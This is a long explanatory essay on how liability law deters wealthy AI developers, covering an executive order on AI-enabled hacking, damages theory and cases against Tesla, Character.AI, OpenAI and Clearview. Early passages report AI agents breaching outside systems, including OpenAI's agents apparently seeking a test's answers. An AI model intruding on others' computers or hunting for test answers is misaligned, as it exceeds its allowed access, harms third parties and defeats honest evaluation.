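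Commentators disagree about whom the order affects. Cohen and colleagues, who are corporate defense lawyers, warn that a company running agents with weakened safeguards may now face prosecutions and lawsuits that it would not have faced earlier in the year. Voss reads the order as aimed at people who deliberately use agents to break into computer systems. The law firm Linklaters points out that the order creates no new offences.

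The order's wording partly supports both readings. "Anyone" includes a company, and a laboratory that runs an agent is using AI in the ordinary sense. One of the order's examples is "breaching any public or private information technology system", which describes what happened to Hugging Face. But the access must be illegal, and an executive order cannot change what the hacking statute requires. If no person intended the access, there may be no crime to prioritise. Another example mentions AI agents directly, but it covers only cases where somebody later uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose, and OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test.

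Section 4 is titled "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and the rest of the order treats AI developers as partners. In it, the government promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", asks companies to help find and fix software flaws, and offers them a voluntary arrangement for showing it their most capable models before release. Officials who need these companies' help have a reason to be careful about indicting them.

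The order therefore makes a prosecution more likely mainly where the case was already strong, such as one against a criminal who uses an agent to steal passwords. It adds nothing to civil liability, since it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against another person in court. A developer's risk depends on what its staff knew. If internal messages confirmed LASST's allegations about the restarted test, prosecutors might be able to argue intent, and the order would direct them to prioritize the case.

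## Does a defendant's wealth weaken liability or strengthen it?

Economists who study liability mostly reject the idea that damages are a weak threat to a rich company. In their models, a rich company responds to damages as well as a modest one does, and the companies that can safely ignore the law are those with too little to lose. The threat can look weak because a company cannot go to prison, so even a successful case usually ends in a payment, and the payment may be small for a rich company. Waymo's parking fines, for example, come to about five cents a trip. The models are persuasive about the ability to pay, but they mostly leave out what a large company can do to avoid a judgment.

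### Chance times size

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a one-in-ten chance of a $1m fine is equivalent to paying $100,000 for certain.

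Civil damages work the same way. Take an AI developer whose tests will cause $10m of harm to outsiders unless it spends $3m on a precaution that prevents it. The precaution is plainly worth its cost to society. But the chance that a court ever holds the company liable is only 0.1, as in the earlier example in which most harms never became cases. The company's expected liability is therefore:

0.1 × $10m = $1m

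Skipping the precaution saves the company $2m on average, whether it is worth $50m or a trillion dollars.

Catching more offenders would help deter crime, but it takes police, judges and investigators. Becker showed that a government can often save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each of them more heavily. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. But fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, which Becker used to explain why serious crimes are punished with prison. Rare but enormous fines can therefore deter only offenders who are rich enough to pay them.

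### Damages that make up for the missing cases

Two law professors with doctorates in economics, Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, carried this reasoning over to civil cases. They argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To cancel out that chance, the total award should equal the harm divided by the chance of liability:

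$10m ÷ 0.1 = $100m

The $100m in damages consists of $10m to compensate the victim and $90m in punitive damages. The developer's expected liability rises to 0.1 × $100m, or $10m, which equals the full harm, so spending $3m on the precaution is now cheaper.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, reasoned similarly in *Kemezy v. Peters* (1996), reprinted in CALI's *Punitive Damages*, a chapter of a free law textbook. He wrote that a serial attacker who is caught only half the time will expect to pay damages for only half the assaults but will still benefit from all of them.

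The rule calls for the largest awards when a harm was easy to hide, and for no punitive damages when everybody was sure to find out, however badly the company behaved. American courts put much more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was. It is also unclear how the rule should treat a company that reports its own agents' intrusion, as OpenAI did in Australia. Reporting the intrusion makes the company more likely to be held liable, so a large multiple would punish it for the report.

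Courts would struggle to apply the formula anyway, because harms that never led to a case leave no record from which a jury could estimate the chance of liability. The US Constitution also limits the multiple. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards would be valid if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages went significantly beyond single digits. A punitive award of $90m on top of $10m in compensation is just within single digits, at nine to one. If the chance of liability were 0.02, the formula would require $500m in total, and the punitive part would be 49 times the compensation.

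### Companies with too little to lose

Multiplying damages adds no deterrence if a company could not pay even the ordinary ones. If the developer has only $5m in assets, it loses $5m whether the court awards $10m or $100m. With a one-in-ten chance of losing that money, its expected liability is $0.5m, so it skips the $3m precaution. Even with damages of $100m, the developer would need more than $30m in assets for its expected liability to exceed the cost of the precaution.

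Shavell had analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof party, in his sense, has too few assets to pay everything that a court could order, and it treats any liability beyond those assets as if it did not exist. In his model, society wants an injurer to choose the level of care that minimises

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *L*

where *x* is the cost of care, *a*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss. If the injurer is strictly liable but its assets, *y*, are smaller than *L*, it puts *y* in place of *L*. It then takes less care than it should, and if its assets are low enough it takes none. It may also start an activity that it should have left alone. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

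He found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that a company with $3m in assets can spend $1m to cut the chance of a $10m accident from 40% to 20%, and that victims always sue. Under strict liability, its expected payment is 0.4 × $3m, or $1.2m, without the precaution. With the precaution it is 0.2 × $2m, or $0.4m, because the company has already spent $1m. The $0.8m saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full $1.2m and the precaution is worth taking. Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness, but its incentive to take precautions depends more on the defendant having money.

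Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who lack the assets to pay an award from the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which nobody brings the injurer to court. A larger award can make up for cases that never reach court, but it doesn't help when the defendant can't pay it.

Small companies that deploy AI can easily be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages they owe. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, describe start-ups that sell automated legal advice to thousands of users at low cost. One systematic error could harm many of those users, and the company's assets might cover little of the damage. A human adviser with equally little money would usually have far fewer clients to harm. Victims of such a company would be much better off if a rich developer were also liable.

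### Should damages rise with the defendant's wealth?

Dividing the harm by the chance of liability gives the same $100m for every company, and Polinsky and Shavell think a company's wealth should not change that figure. They explain why in a brief they filed with the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian research organisation, after an Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $79.5m in punitive damages against Philip Morris.

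Polinsky and Shavell accept that a rich person sometimes needs a heavier threat. If a man wants to destroy his neighbour's flower garden out of spite, damages of $500 might stop him if he has modest means, while a millionaire might need to face $5,000. This is because the benefit is pleasure and the cost is money, which matters less to the millionaire. When the benefit is also money, wealth makes no difference. Anyone who would save $100 by not buying a safety device, but pay $200 in damages as a result, does better to buy the device, rich or poor. Polinsky and Shavell put companies in this category because companies pursue profit.

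They also warn that damages based on wealth would act as a tax on size. Suppose courts set each punitive award at 1% of a company's net worth, and companies commit one punishable wrong for every $100m they are worth. A company worth $100m would pay $1m, or 1% of its value. A company worth $1bn would commit ten wrongs and pay $10m for each, or 10% of its value in total, even though it is no more careless relative to its size.

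The opposing view is that a punishment has to hurt. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Becker quoted and disagreed with, wanted fines to take a fixed share of the offender's fortune. California's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Neal v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (1978), reasoning that an award cannot deter a defendant who can absorb it with little discomfort. Since *Adams v. Murakami* (1991), plaintiffs seeking punitive damages in California have had to present evidence of the defendant's finances. A trillion-dollar company losing $100m is like a household with $200,000 losing $20, which most people would not call a punishment.

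Polinsky and Shavell reply that a company has no feelings. Its shareholders, customers and ordinary employees bear most of the cost of an award, and few of them did anything wrong. Posner made the same distinction in *Kemezy*, writing that a heavy award may be a "mere pinprick" to a very rich person but that this does not apply to institutions. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and John Jeffries, in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* (1989), wanted courts to exclude evidence of wealth when private plaintiffs seek punitive damages. They considered a defendant's wealth irrelevant to deterrence and an improper basis for retribution.

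The economists have the better argument about deterrence, as long as the company weighs financial costs against financial gains. Their argument about punishment is weaker, because an award can also express what a community thinks of the defendant's conduct, a purpose Posner himself listed. The two aims conflict less often than the debate implies. *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard* (Diamond, 1997) adds a wish for retribution to an economic model. In that model, any punitive award reduces efficiency if the defendant already bears the full social cost of its decision, but if it bears less, punitive damages may both improve efficiency and satisfy the wish for retribution. In the example, someone who wants to punish the developer and someone who only wants to deter it can agree on any award up to $100m.

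The exception for spiteful neighbours may matter more for AI than it did for cigarettes. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the leaders of the main AI companies seem to sincerely believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will help decide the fate of humanity. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours making developers insure against catastrophes, but the leaders' public statements support this description. People who believe this want to win for more than money, so damages that would persuade an ordinary business to delay a release may not persuade them, and the richer their company is, the less a given sum will deter them.

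### Fighting five cases for the price of one

So far the chance of liability has been fixed at 0.1, but a defendant can spend money to lower it. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court rarely, from repeat players, such as insurers, which face many similar cases. A repeat player builds expertise, knows the specialists, and can accept losing one case if that improves its position in the rest. It can also settle cases it expects to set an unfavourable precedent and fight those that might set a favourable one. An accident victim cares only about the result of their own case, so they have no reason to accept a worse result in exchange for a better rule later.

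Suppose the developer can spend $2m on legal work, such as research, expert witnesses and an appeal on a central point of law, and this cuts the chance of liability from 0.1 to 0.02. The same work can be used in every similar case. The table shows the developer's total expected cost in millions of dollars.

| What the company does | One harm, $10m damages | One harm, $100m damages | Five harms, $10m damages each | Five harms, $100m damages each |
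|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Pays for the legal effort | 2.2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Pays for a separate precaution against each harm | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Pays for one precaution that prevents every harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With ordinary damages, the legal effort isn't worth its $2m cost in a single case, because it saves only $0.8m. Across five cases it saves $4m, so a repeat player will pay for it. Multiplied damages restore the incentive to be careful in the single case, because fighting then costs $4m in total and the precaution costs only $3m.

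If five harms each need their own precaution, however, fighting costs $12m and prevention costs $15m, so the company fights even though each award would be $100m. A court could correct this by basing the award on the lower chance of liability, which would raise the award to $500m and the cost of fighting to $52m. But the court would need to know how much the company's lawyers had reduced that chance, and the larger award would again face the constitutional limit on the ratio.

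The last row is more encouraging. A software precaution often works everywhere at once, just as one faulty update can affect a whole fleet of cars. If a developer can seal off all its tests for $3m, prevention is by far the cheapest response to multiplied damages, and even with ordinary damages it costs no more than fighting the claims. A large company can spread the cost of its engineers, like that of its lawyers, over many possible harms.

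This advantage comes more from the number of cases than from wealth. Becker observed that the incentive to spend money avoiding a given fine does not depend on the offender's income, since the fine is the same for everyone. A rich company with a single case gains no more from fighting it than a poorer one that could also pay the damages. But the rich company can pay the $2m immediately, while a small company or an injured individual often cannot.

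Amir and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with an airline that refuses to refund a $50 ticket. The passenger would have to pay a lawyer $500, while the airline has one on retainer and pays only $10 more per case. The passenger therefore has little reason to sue, even with an excellent claim. They add that an AI legal adviser costing $10 could change this. If such tools become reliable, they may remove part of the repeat player's advantage in small disputes, though probably not in a technical case that depends on a developer's internal records.

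### Harms larger than the company

In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many of the start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. Trout's company valuations are now far out of date. Trout listed Anthropic at about $60bn, but it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A liability of $20bn would be little more than 1% of that.

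However, a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, not cash on hand, and a disaster large enough to produce a huge judgment would also reduce those expectations. Much of an AI developer's worth lies in its software and staff. Trout points out that intangible assets are often hard to sell when a company defaults, and that employees can leave freely because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. After a disaster, the developer may therefore have less to pay victims with than its earlier market value suggested.

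Some possible harms exceed even a company's full market value. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10bn, so a $5bn precaution that removes the danger is worth buying. But a company worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most $1.75bn, even if a court is certain to hold it liable. It skips the precaution for the same reason as the developer with $5m. Every company is judgment-proof against a large enough harm, and a catastrophe that destroyed the courts would also prevent them from imposing liability. Shavell (2005) later compared minimum assets with compulsory insurance as solutions for smaller injurers, but neither can cover a loss greater than all the money available.

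### Subsidiaries and managers

A rich company can also shield its wealth by putting risky work in a subsidiary, because a parent company is generally not liable for a subsidiary's debts. A group worth a trillion dollars could in principle run its dangerous tests in a subsidiary that owns $5m. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had hit a pedestrian in New York. The man behind the business had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough to make him personally liable.

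Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make a company's owner pay, but they normally require some abuse of the corporate form, not just a company that can't pay. Shavell listed veil piercing among the remedies for judgment-proof injurers, and thought it would reduce risk to the extent that the owner has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. An AI developer that owns a testing subsidiary would meet both conditions. Victims may not need to pierce the veil if the parent's own engineers ran the agents. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company that itself operates a polluting plant can be directly liable for the pollution, even if a subsidiary owns the plant. AI developers would find it hard to stay out of a subsidiary's testing, because the tests need the parent's most valuable models and staff.

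Polinsky and Shavell's brief adds that damages based on wealth would encourage companies to create more subsidiaries. So would any large award, including the $100m that their own formula produces. A group that can easily limit its loss to $5m by setting up a subsidiary has a good reason to do so whenever the expected award is higher.

The manager who decides whether to spend $3m on a precaution does not pay the damages. The spending comes out of this year's budget and may delay a release. The judgment may arrive five years later, after the manager has left, and the shareholders will pay it. Polinsky and Shavell use facts like these to show that punitive damages rarely punish the guilty, who can hide their part in a joint decision, retire or die. But the same facts weaken their claim that companies respond sensibly to the threat of damages, since a company can respond only through its staff.

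They answer that a company that wants profits will delegate safety properly. A large grocery chain, for example, will have somebody in each shop check that a freshly mopped floor is not slippery. This is convincing for floors, because customers slip often enough for head office to notice which shops are careless. But a manager who neglects the risk of a rare catastrophe will usually get away with it for years and look efficient. Trout thinks many AI start-ups worry far more about falling behind competitors than about a remote liability. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash in case of an accident. That is a guess about two people's characters, but it points to a real weakness in a theory that treats the company's money as the manager's own.

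### Large losses and small ones

A defendant's wealth also affects whether anybody sues. Many injured people in the United States rely on a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings, often a third. For a victim with a $10m loss and an even chance of winning, the lawyer's expected fee is about $1.7m. That is enough to attract a good lawyer if the defendant can pay. If the loss is $300,000, perhaps because a business had to rebuild its computers after an intrusion, the expected fee is $50,000. A rich defendant can make the case cost more than that before it reaches a jury.

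Posner (2003) addressed this problem in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc*, a case about bedbugs. Two guests at a Motel 6 were bitten in a room that the company rented out despite knowing of the infestation. The jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Posner did not think wealth alone could justify punitive damages, but he considered it relevant because it lets a company defend itself so aggressively that people with modest claims cannot find a lawyer. The defendant had a net worth of $1.6bn, and Posner remarked on the "great stubbornness" of its defence, according to the property news service Inman (2004).

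The court upheld the punitive award, which was 37 times the compensation. A lawyer taking a third would have earned less than $1,700 per guest from the $5,000 in compensation alone, but almost $64,000 once punitive damages were included. Punitive damages can therefore make a rich defendant more likely to be held liable, as well as increasing what it owes, because they pay for lawsuits that the defendant could otherwise discourage.

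A company's wealth helps its victims because the company can pay large awards and has something to lose. But wealth also lets the company outspend individual claimants and spread that spending over many cases. Someone with a large, provable loss will usually do better against a rich company than a poor one, though a rich company may be the hardest defendant to sue over a small loss unless the court can award far more than the loss.

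## What have wealthy companies paid for harm done by their AI?

By early December 2026, nobody had reported a payment for damage that an AI agent did to an outsider's computers. The evidence on what companies pay therefore comes from cases about cars, chatbots and personal data. The largest jury award in these cases, $243m against Tesla, is slightly less than one day of the company's revenue, and Tesla is still appealing. Most of the other sums are secret because the company settled, or zero because a court annulled the fine or the company ignored it.

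### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. The system controls speed and steering but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

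Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed, that its warnings were inadequate, and that Tesla should not have let it operate on that kind of road. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator and both the law and the owner's manual required him to stay in control.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami valued the losses at $129m and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla, as Tesla (2026) told investors in a quarterly report. The company's total is therefore:

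0.33 × $129m + $200m ≈ $243m

Tesla does not owe McGee's share, about $86m, because Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own fault. Few drivers could pay that much, so victims are likely to recover less when a jury puts more of the blame on an ordinary driver. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed about $43m.

Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60m before the trial, Fortune reported in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The plaintiffs also turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had treated them, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The accident victim Galanter describes cares only about the result of their own case and would probably have taken the money.

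### The missing crash data

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data that included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receiving it, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted.

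The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and had never received the full snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the control units from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. He found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the chip's contents, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

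The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule for them without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to find the data, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering and testing the snapshot, though it may already have paid much of that cost.

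A company that searches carelessly for evidence against itself therefore risks little more than the cost of a proper search, unless the jury hears about it. The jury in this trial did hear about it, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the company would never have hidden the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

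The recovered video partly supports each side. It shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away. A warning that late would have done little to help a man looking at the floor, but a driver watching the road would have seen the stop sign and flashing red light much earlier. The plaintiffs also argued that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away.

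In a separate case in October 2025, another Florida judge ruled more harshly, finding that Tesla had disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over evidence and had done so "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard", according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of the evidence four days before the hearing on whether to punish it.

The Tesla plaintiffs had an independent copy of the evidence because the police had kept a piece of the car. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its data, and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today. If an AI agent attacks someone's server, the victim will have no independent copy of the developer's logs.

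### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or reduce the damages, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. In March, Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Four business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding three more: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups say that none of these was customary in 2019 and that the braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. They warn that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if such verdicts stand.

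The first two technologies did exist. General Motors had sold a system with both, Super Cruise, since 2017, though only on one Cadillac model. The groups' better argument is that Autopilot didn't cause the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator himself and would have crashed in any car. The plaintiffs answer that he looked away because he trusted Autopilot, and that Tesla's marketing had encouraged that trust.

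Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sided with Tesla, even though he was suing OpenAI over the safety of its products. He and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

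The limit on punitive damages could substantially reduce what Tesla owes even if it loses every other argument. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla says the two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs accept that there was a cap but disagree about which compensatory figure to multiply. If it is Tesla's own $43m share, the cap is about $128m, which would cut the total damages Tesla owes to about $170m. The jury's $200m punitive award would stand if the figure is the full $129m, because the cap would then be $387m.

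An appeal costs a company like Tesla very little. Federal judgments earn interest at a rate tied to US government debt, which was roughly 4% at the time of the verdict, or about $10m a year on $243m. Tesla can earn a similar return on its own cash and short-term investments, which totaled $44.7bn in March 2026. The plaintiffs cannot spend the award until the case is over. Tesla told investors it had set aside only an "immaterial" amount for the case. That may reflect confidence in the appeal, but even the whole award would be a modest loss for a company with so much cash.

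### Chatbots and deaths

The chatbot lawsuits are about what an AI system said to someone, while the 2026 intrusions involved agents acting on other people's computers. A chatbot's words usually cause harm by influencing what the reader decides to do, so the company can dispute whether they made the difference. When an agent deletes a file, it causes the damage directly.

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the service's chatbots, modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

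Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they left to start the company. Google later rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology, but it did not own the company. By suing Google as well, Garcia gained a defendant that could pay almost any award.

Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and four other families. The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the claims included negligence and wrongful death, and the court filings contained neither the terms nor an admission of liability. The families may have received a lot or very little. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400bn in 2025, so even a hypothetical payment of $100m would have been about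 0.025% of that.

Before then, in November 2025, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but politicians and regulators were also pressing the company.

The settlement also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the settlement with the decision of social media companies to fight similar claims about young people's mental health. Character.AI and Google may face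 many more such cases, so they had good reason to avoid an unfavorable precedent.

A related defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is a poor defence for a chatbot's output, because the company's own model writes the text. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. Neither defence would help a developer much if its agent broke into a server, because the claim would be about the break-in, not anything the agent published.

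OpenAI faces similar suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Of all the chatbot cases, this one is the most like an AI agent's attack on an outsider, because her son, not she, had the conversations that allegedly led to her death. As of early December 2026, no jury verdict appears to have been reported in a chatbot death case against Character.AI, Google or OpenAI.

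### Fines that nobody collected

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, after a data breach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15m and ordered a public awareness campaign. Its accusations included failing to report the breach and training models on personal data without a valid legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period.

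A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judge ruled that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up its base in Ireland in February 2024, after the investigation began but before the fine.

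The Garante's initial order affected OpenAI much more than its later fine did. The Garante restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. OpenAI lost business immediately under the order, as Waymo did under California's freeway ban, whereas a court suspended the fine within five months.

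Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from billions of online photographs, appears to have avoided paying its European fines without winning in court. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €95m in total, including a €5.2m penalty in France for ignoring an earlier order. The company had no office in the EU and said EU law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, saying Clearview had ignored the authorities. By then there was no public sign that any authority had collected its fines.

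Clearview did contest a British fine of £7.5m. A tribunal overturned it in 2023, again for lack of jurisdiction, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator had jurisdiction and sent the case back.

Clearview is not a rich company. Its annual revenue was reportedly about $16m, so the EU fines would have taken around six years of revenue. When Americans sued over their photographs, it could not afford a large cash settlement, and in 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave them a 23% stake, worth perhaps $52m. Clearview avoided paying the EU fines because it had no assets in Europe to seize. OpenAI and Google have European offices and customers, so ignoring a fine would be much harder for them than challenging it.

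### Arbitration and secrecy

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In 2022, Tesla owners brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, over how the company advertised its driver-assistance technology. The court sent four of the five named plaintiffs to arbitration. In August 2025, it allowed a class action limited to Californians who had no arbitration agreement, but the Ninth Circuit undid that decision in October 2026, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

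Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington state, went to arbitration and recovered the $10,600 he had paid for Tesla's Full Self-Driving package. He could judge the strength of his own claim, but a customer who had to hire a lawyer might spend more than the refund. An arbitrator's decision also does not require the company to refund anyone else.

Arbitration clauses generally do not bind people who never agreed to them. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the Tesla that hit them, so their case could go before a public jury. Most third parties harmed by an AI agent would have the same advantage, although a business that also uses the developer's products may have agreed to such a clause.

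Confidential settlements hide what a company did as well as what it paid. Thadani and Siddiqui write that the evidence and hours of testimony in the *Benavides* trial gave an unprecedented view of how Tesla defends itself. If the plaintiffs had accepted the confidential offer, much of that would have stayed private, including the sealed ruling on the missing data. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said he would ask for more than $1bn in his next jury trial, over the death of a 15-year-old, but Tesla settled that case in September 2025 before it reached a jury. Tesla settled another Autopilot death suit a year later, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

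Both settlements came after the $243m verdict, which suggests that one large public loss can improve the offers later victims receive. It is impossible to say by how much without knowing the settlement amounts.

### Payments compared with revenue

| Case | Position by early December 2026 | Sum | Time since the harm | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict upheld by the trial judge, appeal pending | $243m | 6 years 3 months to the verdict; over 7½ years without a final ruling | 0.26% (2025) |
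| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled | Secret | 1 year 11 months to the settlement | Unknown |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | Annulled | €15m, reduced to nothing | 3 years from the data breach to the annulment | About 0.4% (2024, reported), had it stood |
| EU fines on Clearview AI | No reported payment | About €95m | Over 4 years since the first fine | About 600% (reported) |

Tesla's loss would matter more to shareholders than its share of revenue suggests, because they care about profit. The company made a profit of $477m in the first quarter of 2026, and the verdict would take about half of that. Tesla could afford one payment of that size, but not one every few months.

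Companies have paid much more when a statute set penalties or damages for each violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4bn over facial recognition in Facebook photographs, about 1% of its revenue for the previous year. The state's law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5bn, or roughly $3,000 a book, for downloading their work from pirate libraries. American copyright law lets owners claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving what they lost.

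In both cases, the company was sued for something its people had decided to do, so neither is a precedent for an agent that acts unexpectedly. But they show that a rich AI company will pay a significant share of its revenue when the law combines thousands of small claims. Nothing comparable exists for intrusions by AI agents, where each victim has to prove its own loss.

### The cases that nobody can count

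Before *Benavides*, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. Courts had dismissed others. The $243m verdict in that case is famous partly because it was so unusual, and it is weak evidence of what the average victim receives.

Cases that reach a jury also differ from the rest. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides usually settle when they agree about who would win, because a trial would only add costs. Trials therefore tend to involve cases whose outcome is uncertain. A company's clearest wrongs may never reach a jury, because its lawyers recognise them and the company pays early.

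Secret settlements can hide much of what a company pays, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company's product seriously harms a hundred people. Sixty never sue, thirty settle in secret for $2m each, nine lose at trial and one wins $243m. The company pays $303m altogether, or about $3m per victim. If the secret settlements were worth $10m each, it would pay $543m, or about $5.4m per victim. The public would see the same ten trial results in both cases.

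If an appeals court then overturned the verdict, the average would fall to $0.6m with the smaller settlements and $3m with the larger ones. The company's lawyers know which figure is right because they negotiated every settlement, but the next victim has to decide whether an offer is fair without knowing what any of the other thirty accepted.

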